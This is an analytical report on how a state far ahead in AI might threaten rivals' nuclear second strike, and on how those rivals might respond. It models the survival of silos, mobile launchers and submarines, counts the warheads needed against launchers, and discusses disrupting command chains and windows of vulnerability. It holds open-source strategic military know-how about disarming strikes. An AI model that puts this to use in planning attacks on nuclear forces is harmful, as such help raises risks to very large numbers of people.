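# How Rival Nuclear States Would Respond If AI Superiority Threatened Their Second Strike

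## Second-strike forces and how AI could threaten them

Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, the strength of that threat depends on the defender's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which is called a second strike. If two states can each deliver a second strike that inflicts unacceptable damage, launching a first strike is suicidal for either.

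The effect reaches well beyond nuclear war. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times larger and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet Washington has little leverage over anything Moscow cares enough about, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. This protection has limits. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A second strike protects the few things for which a state might plausibly risk destruction, such as its territory and its regime, and a state that lost its second strike would have to worry about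 those too.

A state's warhead count is a poor guide to how safe its second strike is. Britain has about 225 warheads, and around 40 of them are at sea at any moment on a single submarine. An enemy that destroyed every British base would still face those 40. A state with ten times as many warheads in a dozen depots, all known to the enemy, might have nothing left to fire. Simple arithmetic makes the point:

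R = N × s × c × (1 − d)

Here R is the number of warheads that reach the attacker, N the number the victim began with, s the share that survives the first strike, c the share of survivors whose crews receive a valid order and can fire, and d the share of fired warheads that missile defences stop. With invented figures of 600 warheads, 5 per cent survival, 80 per cent of survivors able to fire and half of those fired intercepted, 12 warheads would reach the attacker. Doubling N doubles R only if the new weapons are as hard to destroy as the old ones; extra missiles at a base the enemy has already located add nothing. The formula makes the victim's position look better than it is in one respect, because it treats losses as smooth averages when real losses are uneven. Sinking one submarine destroys all its warheads, and cutting one communications link can leave many launchers without orders.

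### What protects each kind of weapon

Survivability, the likelihood that a weapon outlasts the first strike and can still be fired, has a different source for each type of launcher.

A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile. Nobody can hide a silo for long. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite images to describe three fields in China's northern deserts with 320 new silos, each about three kilometres from the next. Because the silos are hardened and spaced apart, an attacker must use at least one warhead on each, and the fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads make the attack easier, since one missile can threaten as many as ten silos. Launching quickly is a further protection, and Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes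 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). Better sensors would help an attacker little, because the attacker already knows where the silos are.

Bombers are exposed on the ground and survive by taking off in time or scattering to other airfields. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged several Russian strategic bombers with drones in 2025. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, puts Russia's fleet at about 67 bombers before 2025 and about 60 afterwards. It also reports that Russia had spread significant numbers of them across three other bases. China has dug tunnels wide enough for bombers at one of its bomber bases.

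Mobile launchers are large vehicles that carry and fire a missile. They survive by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia depends on them heavily. *Current status*, an online tally of Russian forces, lists 198 road-mobile systems among about 310 land-based long-range missiles in January 2026. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 132 Chinese road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and another 300 for the shorter-range DF-26, of which perhaps a third have a nuclear role. The United States has none, according to Winter-Levy because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highway.

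A mobile missile launcher is a truck with no concrete around it, so an attacker who knows where it is and can hit it before it moves can almost certainly destroy it. Kristensen and colleagues publish the coordinates of China's missile brigades, and a launcher in its garage at one of those bases is no better hidden than a silo. China also stores most of its warheads apart from the missiles. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues judge it impossible for any attacker to stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because the launchers can shelter in tunnels across vast mountainous areas and because an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension in which crews could fit the warheads. Their judgement concerns today's attackers, and AI would have to enable a future attacker to prevent even that limited retaliation.

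Missile submarines survive by staying undetected. Seawater is almost opaque to radar and distorts sound, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Modern boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other under water. Strategists therefore usually rank submarines as the safest part of a nuclear force, though the ranking fits some navies better than others. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first boats of China's present class were roughly a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian or American ones. In a war China would probably keep its missile submarines in protected waters close to home, and from the South China Sea their missiles cannot reach the continental United States. Submarines are also easy to find in port, and satellite images showed all six Chinese missile submarines at a naval base or a shipyard on 8 March 2026.

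### The nine nuclear states

The table gives usable warheads in January 2026, excluding retired ones that await dismantling. The numbers come from Kristensen and Korda. The last column is less certain for the last four states than for the first five, because their governments disclose little and we inferred the entries from the forces each one fields.

| State | Warheads | Launchers | Part meant to survive |
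|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Silo and mobile missiles; 13 missile submarines; about 60 bombers; many shorter-range systems | Submarines and mobile launchers |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 silo missiles; 14 missile submarines; 65 bombers; fighter aircraft | Submarines |
| China | 620 | 343 silos, not all loaded; about 430 mobile launchers, many of them conventional; 6 missile submarines; 20 bombers | Mobile launchers, and submarines to a lesser degree |
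| France | 290 | 4 missile submarines; about 50 aircraft | Submarines |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 4 missile submarines | Submarines |
| India | 190 | 88 land-based launchers; 3 missile submarines; 48 aircraft | Probably mobile launchers now, submarines later |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft | Probably mobile launchers |
| Israel | 90 | 50 land-based launchers; about 50 aircraft; 5 submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | Possibly the submarines |
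| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles, number uncertain | Probably mobile launchers |

These estimates are becoming less reliable. New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had stopped supplying its data well before that. For China, Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, but their own search of satellite images found no widespread loading of missiles there.

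The totals also don't show how much of each force is ready. Russia and the United States have nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), Pakistan stores all of its warheads, mostly in the south of the country, and India stores nearly all of its own. An attacker who found the storage sites before the warheads were moved would not need to find the launchers.

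### Three routes to a weaker second strike

In this report, the "AI leader" is a state that has pulled far ahead in AI. Most writers have the United States in mind. Its "rivals" are the nuclear states whose second strike it could then threaten. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, described three ways the leader could do this, which correspond to the terms s, c and d in the formula above.

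The AI leader could find a rival's nuclear weapons and destroy them. Attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces and their command are called counterforce, and one that leaves the victim unable to retaliate is a disarming strike, or in older jargon a "splendid first strike". A state able to do this to its rivals would have nuclear primacy. AI might help by combining faint signals from satellites, undersea sensors, intercepted messages and spies into a continuously updated map of where the launchers are. To disarm a rival completely, the attacker would have to locate every submarine and every mobile launcher at the same moment. Strategists disagree about whether an attacker might settle for destroying most of them to limit the damage it suffers in return.

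An attacker could also leave the weapons alone and cut them off from the people who give the orders. Command and control, meaning the people, sensors and communications by which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use, often depends on very few individuals. Analysts believe that three men in Russia hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch, and that President Putin needs one of the other two to sign with him. In China the decision belongs to the Central Military Commission. In the United States, as far as the public knows, the president alone decides, and Goldstein and Salib imagine AI-piloted drones killing him to cause a period of confusion. They add that American nuclear weapons are not networked and so cannot be hacked directly, though the systems that carry launch orders might be easier to attack. The attacker could never fully test its plan against the command network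 beforehand, and the paralysis might last only hours, with the weapons still intact.

The AI leader could also try to shoot down the missiles its rival fires back. This would be very difficult on its own against Russia, which has about 1,800 strategic warheads on its missiles or at its bomber bases. It looks more feasible against the dozen or so that might survive a disarming strike, so missile defence matters most as a complement to finding and destroying the rival's weapons. Goldstein and Salib describe a way around missile defence, in which a weaker state hides a large stockpile in a remote place and threatens to detonate it there, causing a nuclear winter that would harm everyone. Interceptors couldn't stop this, but the stockpile would still have to stay hidden.

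The main concern is that AI could help find a rival's nuclear weapons, because most of the weapons that states count on to survive a first strike depend on hiding. A rival can prepare for a broken chain of command by giving orders in advance, and it can try to overwhelm a missile defence with numbers, but both remedies work only if it still has weapons to fire.

Estimates of how close any state is to such a capability are mostly conjecture. No public evidence shows that an AI leader can track all of a major rival's mobile launchers and submarines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligent AI would find them with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They accept that AI may improve detection dramatically, but note that physics limits how much usable information can travel through churning seawater,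 and they warn against assuming that no task will be too hard for AI. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, where analysts assume it mainly does support work such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators. This work concerns how states manage their own weapons, so it is not evidence either way about whether AI could find a rival's.

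AI would add to rivals' fear that their nuclear forces might not survive an attack, which already shapes their budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials have voiced concern about the survivability of their forces in the face of American long-range conventional weapons and missile defences. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that protection against a first strike is also one of China's motives for its new silos.

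### What a rival could do, and how to forecast it

A rival that saw its second strike slipping away would have seven broad responses to choose from, and could combine several of them:

- It could hide its weapons better, with more movement, more tunnels, decoys and jamming.
- It could build more weapons, or more kinds of weapon, so that some get through whatever the attacker finds.
- It could plan to fire sooner, either by launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles and before any has landed, or by using nuclear weapons early in a crisis.
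- It could delegate, giving subordinates authority in advance to fire under stated conditions (predelegation) or handing the decision to an automated system.
- It could sabotage the leader's AI programme, or go further and attack it openly before the advantage is complete.
- It could ally with other threatened states, pooling warning data, technology or promises of support.
- It could accommodate the leader, by living with its own vulnerability, making concessions or negotiating terms.

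A forecast of which of these responses a rival would choose has to begin with an estimate of what would survive the worst attack, because a state that would still have fifty warheads to fire is in a different position from one that would have none. The next step is to establish what the rival's leaders know and believe, since they will act on that even though they may badly overestimate or underestimate what would survive. Precedents come third, chiefly missile defence and the American tracking of Soviet submarines during the Cold War, because they show what governments did when they had similar fears. After that, it makes sense to weigh the responses one at a time for cost, speed and danger, and to make a separate forecast for each state, since Russia, with thirteen missile submarines, is unlikely to choose the same response as Pakistan, which has none.

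## Estimating how many weapons would survive

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker must detect it, identify it, track it until a warhead arrives, and then hit it. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given weapon about 92 per cent of the time, so about eight of 100 launchers would survive.

### How good the finder would have to be

Let p be the chance that the attacker destroys any one hidden weapon, and assume for now that the outcomes for different weapons are independent. If there are n weapons, the chance of destroying all of them is pⁿ, and on average n(1 − p) survive.

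| Chance of destroying each weapon (p) | Chance of destroying all 100 launchers | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance of destroying all of 5 submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 | 77% |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | 99.5% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would still probably miss at least one in a force of 100. Against Russia's 198 road-mobile launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be only 14 per cent. Small forces are far easier to eliminate, so a state with only a few submarines at sea depends heavily on each one staying hidden.

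This arithmetic is weak because it assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose the 95 per cent figure comes from a single detection method that works against either all 100 launchers or none of them, with a 95 per cent chance of working. The average number of survivors is still five. But the attacker now has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, compared with 0.6 per cent if the outcomes were independent, and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none.

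Real forces lie between these extremes. Launchers of one type use the same radios, follow the same procedures and look alike from above, so a method that exposes one may expose them all. A breakthrough in sensing would have the same effect. Detection errors can also affect the whole force. Software trained to recognise launchers from peacetime pictures may miss every one if crews fit new covers in a crisis. As a result, pⁿ can badly understate the danger to the rival, and a force with an average of five survivors could either always keep a few weapons or usually lose everything.

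### Mobile launchers

Armed forces have hunted missile trucks for decades, mostly those carrying conventional warheads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) says this hunt is extending to nuclear missiles, giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

Radar satellites are the main tool because radar works at night and through cloud. In imaging mode, a satellite combines the echoes it collects along its path into a picture that can show a parked vehicle, although the sharpest pictures cover only a small area. In moving-target mode, it detects vehicles because their motion changes the frequency of their echoes, and it loses them when they stop. Radar cannot detect vehicles inside mountain tunnels, and hills can block the view. A satellite in low orbit disappears over the horizon within minutes, so continuous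 watch requires a constellation.

Receivers on satellites and aircraft can pick up radio traffic from launch crews and locate its source. This is of little use when crews keep radio silence or talk over buried cables.

The attacker then has to tell the launchers from ordinary lorries, and AI adds most at this step. Software could examine pictures of an entire country every few minutes, which no staff of human analysts could do. It could also combine a blurred image with a radio intercept and the known habits of a particular brigade. But because launchers are rare, even an accurate program would raise many false alarms. In a region with 100 launchers and 100,000 other vehicles of similar size, a program that recognises 99 per cent of the launchers, and mistakes only one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a launcher, would report 99 real launchers and 100 false ones. The attacker would have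 to use twice as many warheads or spend time looking again.

The longer an attack takes after a mobile launcher is last sighted, the larger the area the launcher could be in. A launcher that drives at speed v for a time t may be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. At 40 kilometres an hour, 15 minutes gives a radius of 10 kilometres and an area of about 314 square kilometres. Halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter. The delay runs from the last sighting to the explosion, so it includes the time needed to send the image to the ground, recognise the launcher, give the order and fly the missile to its target.

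To convert the area into a number of warheads, we need a lethal radius r, the distance within which an explosion wrecks a launcher. We assume 3 kilometres, though the real value depends on the size of the warhead, the height of the explosion and how sturdy the vehicle is. Dividing the area the launcher could have reached by the area one warhead covers gives a minimum of (vt/r)² warheads for each launcher.

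| Delay | Radius | Area | Minimum warheads per launcher | Minimum for 198 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 sq km | 45 | 8,910 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 12 | 2,376 |
| 7.5 minutes | 5 km | 79 sq km | 3 | 594 |
| 4.5 minutes | 3 km | 28 sq km | 1 | 198 |

On these assumptions, America's 3,700 usable warheads would be enough to destroy Russia's road-mobile force after a delay of seven or eight minutes, but not after half an hour. The minimum warhead counts are somewhat too low, because the lethal circles must overlap to cover a larger circle. But heavy trucks have to stay on passable ground, so an attacker with good maps could leave out much of the larger circle. The lethal radius matters more than either correction, since halving it to 1.5 kilometres would roughly quadruple the number of warheads needed.

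AI could nearly eliminate the delay between imaging a mobile launcher and ordering a strike, but the launcher could still move while the missile was in flight. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Govind Pimpale, 2026) estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. A launcher can drive nearly 7 kilometres in that time, so the attacker would need at least five warheads for each launcher. The attacker could use fewer only if satellites kept tracking the launcher and sent new coordinates to the missile in flight.

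Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also expects greater accuracy to permit very small warheads with little fallout, which would make a first strike easier for leaders to contemplate. That may be true of attacks on silos, but moving launchers are harder to destroy with small warheads. If the lethal radius were 500 metres, a launcher could drive out of it in 45 seconds.

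*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines these pieces in linked models of attacks on a major nuclear power and on a weaker one. MacDonald simulated how often constellations of radar satellites would detect a launcher, modelled the attacker's uncertainty about its location, and laid patterns of warheads over the places it could be. Tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less safe.

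Pimpale argues that AI could automate most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military spacecraft expensive, and so cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A satellite constellation would then cost a few tens of billions of dollars, which the United States or China could easily afford. Cheaper satellites would not change MacDonald's finding about countermeasures, because a launcher could still hide from them by driving into a tunnel.

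An attacker could avoid having to track mobile launchers by striking before they leave their bases. In the essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers this the most feasible version of the attack. He writes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so the attacker would not know the positions of only a few submarines at sea. Tracking launchers on the road would matter only if the rival had already raised its alert level. An estimate of survivability therefore has to include an assumption about how much warning the rival had, and for mobile launchers this may matter more than the quality of the attacker's sensors.

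### Submarines

Since radar hardly penetrates seawater, submarine hunters rely mainly on sonar. Passive sonar listens for machinery and propellers. It does not give the listener away, but it usually reveals only the direction of a noise, and its range has shrunk as submarines have become quieter.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Tom Stefanick (2025) quotes estimates from a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide gap through which Chinese submarines can reach the Pacific. An array of microphones towed behind an American ship would detect a slow submarine there at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at up to 49 kilometres. A large array fixed to the seabed would detect the slow submarine at between 5 and 63 kilometres. These estimates vary widely because conditions in the sea do too. For example, background noise in the deep part of the South China Sea can change by a factor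 of 100 between winter and summer.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But the submarine can detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives the submarine a warning and a chance to leave.

AI can separate a submarine's sound from background noise better than older software, at least where there are enough recordings to train it. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez (2026) examined the main technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and he called the gain evolutionary rather than revolutionary. A program sensitive enough to catch a very quiet submarine will also report many other noises as submarines, and a series of these false reports can look like a real submarine's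 track. Stefanick cites theoretical work finding that tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become dense enough.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the earth's magnetic field. According to Stefanick, hunters can detect this distortion at about 1,000 metres. Some developers claim 6 kilometres for new quantum sensors. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that works at six times the range must be 216 times as sensitive. AI might help subtract natural magnetic noise, but such a sensitive instrument would be easy to fool with a decoy. Even with a range of 6 kilometres, the sensor would have to come close to a submarine that could be anywhere in millions of square kilometres.

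Satellites could cover those distances, and Pimpale's case for finding submarines begins with them. A moving submarine leaves a wake that can spread to the surface, where radar sometimes detects it. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong, and missile submarines on patrol move slowly and stay deep. AI might recognise a fainter pattern in the radar image than a human analyst would, but only if the wake disturbs the surface.

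Pimpale's other satellite method uses lasers, which he says could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Stefanick's calculations suggest that the laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second, at about 2 kilowatts, to be sure of hitting a hull 10 metres wide several times. A rich state could probably build such a laser. Clouds are a harder problem, and typical cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50 and nearly 80 per cent. If clouds hide a submarine for 12 hours while it moves at 10 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square kilometres when the sky clears.

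Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings, and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. AI would help the drones navigate and make decisions without a crew, but energy is a tighter limit. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an improved fuel system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour before running out of energy after 12 days. One drone would therefore have to hand the pursuit to another, at a place that depends on where the submarine goes. If drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres, keeping one within signalling range everywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones.

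Stefanick considers this impractical, and at today's prices it surely is. It would be less impractical if AI reduced the cost of each drone by a factor of ten, and the attacker would need only a quarter as many drones if they could signal over 20 kilometres. But the longer range would require a louder signal, which the submarine could hear more easily, and Stefanick doubts that even the 10-kilometre signal would go unnoticed.

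Other writers are more pessimistic about submarines. An article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that submarines will remain formidable but "will no longer move unseen". Asia Times reports Chinese claims that an AI system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, responded that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if each of the 14 American missile submarines had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the attacker would have only a 49 per cent chance of destroying them all.

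The best open calculation of how long a search would take is also Stefanick's, and his assumptions favour the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each, inside the protected waters that Russia and China are likely to use. The United States knows the boundaries and sends two attack submarines into each area. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, with no false alarms, and the defender does nothing to stop it. Each pair then covers 400 square kilometres an hour and the whole area in about 63 days. Because the missile submarine is moving as well, it can slip into water that the pair has already searched, so the chance of having found it after t days is roughly:

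1 − e^(−t/63)

The chance of having found all five submarines is about 10 per cent after 60 days and about 77 per cent after 180 days. By 180 days, the chance of having found any given submarine is about 95 per cent.

If AI improved signal processing enough to double the detection range, each pair would cover twice the area in an hour. By the same formula, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10 to about 45 per cent. That is a large gain from a moderate improvement, but the force would still be more likely than not to keep at least one submarine hidden for the full 60 days.

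Finding all five submarines over several months is also much easier than destroying them all at once. If a hunter finds its target on day 20 and sinks it, the rival may realise that its deterrent is under attack when the submarine fails to report. If the hunter waits, it has to follow the submarine quietly until the other hunters have found theirs. In protected waters, the defender's sensors would also be searching for the hunters. If each lone hunter had an even chance of finding its target before being detected, the chance that all five would succeed is about 3 per cent. The campaign would also occupy attack submarines that the United States would badly need elsewhere in the war. Sending ten against China and ten against Russia would take up 20 of the roughly 50 it had in 2022.

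American submarines are harder to find than Russian or Chinese ones because they are quieter and patrol an area at least ten times as large. Stefanick expects all three countries to keep a survivable force at sea for the next 20 years and beyond, and Sanchez also sees no threat in the near term. Both assessed previously proposed technologies, so their forecasts are much weaker evidence about a sensor that an advanced AI might invent. A single such invention could expose many submarines at once.

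### Silos and the force as a whole

For silos, the attacker's main problem is accuracy. If half of all warheads land within a distance m of the target, and a warhead must land within a distance r to destroy it, the chance of success with one working warhead is:

1 − 0.5^((r/m)²)

If r is 200 metres, a warhead with an m of 200 metres destroys the silo half the time. Halving m to 100 metres raises the chance to 94 per cent, and using two such warheads raises it to 99.6 per cent. Two of these warheads aimed at each of China's 320 new silos would leave about one silo intact on average, if every warhead worked and the missiles were still in their silos when the warheads arrived.

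The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017), who had argued in 2006 that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, contend that better accuracy has undermined hardening and that a revolution in remote sensing has undermined concealment. The silo arithmetic supports their claim about hardening. They are also right that remote sensing is making weapons harder to hide, but MacDonald and Stefanick both analyzed particular detection systems and found that countermeasures, or the size of the search, would leave the hidden weapons reasonably safe.

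A whole force may be much safer or much less safe than any one part of it, depending on the alert level. In an invented example, if a peacetime attack caught every launcher and silo missile in place, and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of two submarines at sea, its chance of complete success would be 90 per cent. If the rival instead had 198 launchers on the road and 10 submarines at sea, that chance would drop to about 8 per cent, even if the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine. This calculation treats the two parts of the force as independent, but Pimpale proposes to use the same radar satellites against launchers and submarines, so anything that blinded the satellites could save both.

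In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020) used a simplified nuclear exchange model of China's whole force to test whether it could have retaliated after a Soviet first strike in 1984 and an American one in 2000 and 2010. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". China has since added hundreds of silos, so the 2010 result is a poor guide to its present force.

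Kristensen and colleagues judge that no attacker could stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles. They and Wu partly answer different questions, so their conclusions conflict less than they may seem to. If a Chinese missile had a 60 per cent chance of getting through, American planners could not count on being safe, even though Chinese planners could not count on retaliating.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

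The political scientist James Fearon argued in 2025 that an attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success, because a disarming strike happens only once and nobody can test it beforehand. If he is right, even a state with a very large lead in AI would have to guess whether its strike would work.

Statistics strongly supports his argument. After N trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying 100 launchers, the attacker needs p to be about 99.9 per cent. Showing that p is so high would take some 3,000 trials in a row without a miss, under conditions like those of the real attack. AI could simulate the attack millions of times, but every run would rely on the same assumptions about how Russian crews respond to an alert. The attacker also cannot be sure that it knows n. If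 it has a perfect track on 100 launchers and the rival owns 103, its tests will not reveal the other three.

Some parts of the attack are easier to test than Fearon's argument implies. A state that believes it is tracking a submarine can predict when and where the boat will return to port, then check with a satellite picture. It can do the same with launchers that go out on exercise. Several years of such checks would show whether its tracking worked in peacetime, and the rival might never know about them. The state could also try out its sensors on its own submarines and trucks. But it could not observe how the rival would behave once alarmed, when crews might use routes and equipment never shown in peacetime.

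The need for certainty also depends on what the attacker wants. Wu explains in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China's deterrent relies on keeping an enemy from feeling confident of a completely successful first strike, but that this works only if the uncertainty is high enough. For example, if failure would harm the attacker ten times as much as success would benefit it, and doing nothing would bring neither harm nor benefit, the attack makes sense only when the chance of success is above 91 per cent. Untested systems could hardly justify that much confidence. But if the attacker believes that the enemy is about to fire anyway, it expects to be harmed if it does nothing. An attack that would probably destroy most of the enemy's weapons could then look better than waiting, and a rough estimate might be enough to act on.

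Fearon's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a leading state that insists on suffering no retaliation would deliberately strike in peacetime. It gives a rival much less reassurance in a severe crisis, or if the leading state would settle for limiting the damage. The rival's planners would also have difficulty predicting the result of an attack, since they cannot rehearse it either and know even less about how good the leading state's sensors are.

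## Judging what a rival would know and believe

A government that fears for its second strike acts on what its generals and intelligence services tell it. If they report that an enemy can track its submarines, the government will probably change how it uses them, whether or not the report is true. If they report no such threat, it will carry on as before. Until an attack, the true capability of the state leading in AI can influence its rival only through the evidence the rival receives.

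Governments are likely to have poorer evidence about AI than about older weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments with the same information could easily disagree about which of them is ahead.

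### What a rival could see

Some threats to a second strike require a lot of building in plain view. If the United States filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, its rivals would notice and have time to respond, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. Better processing of existing data is much harder to notice. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. If a new AI system could suddenly work through all of them and locate Russian and Chinese missile launchers, the two countries might not know that anything had changed.

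| Threat | What a rival could observe | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Launches, orbits and the number of satellites | How well software recognises launchers in the images |
| Undersea sensors and drones | Cable-laying ships, and some of the devices | The range at which they detect a quiet submarine |
| Interceptors | Sites, budgets and flight tests | How well they tell warheads from decoys |
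| Better processing of existing data | Almost nothing, unless someone leaks or spies | Nearly everything |

A rival that cannot see the leader's software can still assume the worst about it and plan around the sensors, because no program can find a launcher that no sensor has recorded. If the rival knows when each radar satellite passes overhead, it can keep its launchers under cover at those times. This works less well against spies, intercepted messages and hacked networks, because the rival doesn't know what the leader has already collected. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

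The research behind a new sensor could also become harder to detect. During the Cold War, such work took large laboratories, many people and years of trials, which foreign intelligence services could notice. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI might make discoveries inside a small data centre that an adversary would find essentially impossible to observe.

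The leading state also has some choice about what to reveal. To coerce a rival with a capability, it has to let the rival know the capability exists, which also shows the rival what to fix. If it were preparing for war, it would prefer to keep the capability secret. A rival's planners know that the leading state's public statements are a poor guide to its best methods, so official silence will not reassure them much.

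### Two speeds and the window of vulnerability

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster than a state can adapt, that state faces a window of vulnerability until its countermeasures are ready. A sudden leap in AI or a slow bureaucracy in the rival state could open such a window.

We can write this as a simple formula. Suppose that after an AI breakthrough the leader needs F years to turn it into a working capability. The rival takes N years from the same breakthrough to notice, and then A years to adapt. The length of the window is:

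W = N + A − F

If W is zero or less, the countermeasures are ready in time and no window opens. The figures below are invented.

| Case | F | N | A | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellite constellation | 6 | 1 | 4 | None |
| New satellite constellation, slow rival | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 years |
| Better software for existing data | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 years |
| Better software, but the rival can respond within weeks | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | About 2 years |

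In the last case, the rival can protect itself almost at once by sending its launchers out of their garrisons, but it stays exposed for two years because it doesn't know it needs to. If a threat is visible, the rival's main problem is how fast it can build, but it could leave even excellent countermeasures unused against a threat it can hardly see.

A rival can also start adapting before it has any evidence, which makes N negative in the formula. Russia or China might decide that AI will probably threaten their submarines someday and begin work now. That would make them much safer if the threat arrived, but would waste a lot of money if it didn't.

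F is probably longer for the leader than AI researchers tend to assume. Winter-Levy argues that even if the technology changed overnight, the armed forces would have to test it and rewrite their plans around it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A sensible president would have doubts, and resolving them would take time. But the rival cannot observe those doubts either, and may assume the leader is ready sooner than it is.

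Pruet and colleagues illustrate how wide the gap between the two speeds could become. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast as it does today, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as much as it would in a century at the present pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines and plans to operate them into the 2080s. At the present pace, these boats would face roughly fifty years of progress in sensing after 2030. In the scenario, they would face twice that much before the twelfth boat had made its first deployment.

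This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting dates. It also covers only scientific progress. Someone would still have to manufacture the sensors, install them and test them at sea. Existing submarines can also adapt, for example by moving more slowly or staying in defended waters. But the basic worry doesn't depend on the factor of ten. If progress were only three times as fast as today, fifty years of progress at today's rate would take about 17 years. The newest submarines would still have decades left to serve, and no navy could design new classes fast enough to keep up.

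How long the rival thinks it has to respond matters as well as how long it really has. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state which thinks it has time to respond is less likely to attack preemptively. A rival that wrongly thinks it has only months could behave much more dangerously than one that correctly thinks it has five years.

### How many surviving weapons are enough

A rival also has to decide how many surviving weapons it needs. Suppose AI allowed the United States to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's 300 long-range warheads, leaving 30. Most academic specialists think this would change very little. In their view, unless the attacker is highly confident of destroying every warhead, the remaining warheads can still do unbearable harm, and it makes little difference which side has more weapons left.

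The other view is called damage limitation, and Winter-Levy says it has long been American policy. Its supporters think losing twenty American cities would be far worse than losing two, so being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile even if some get through. They add that an enemy who believes the United States can do this will take its threats to escalate more seriously.

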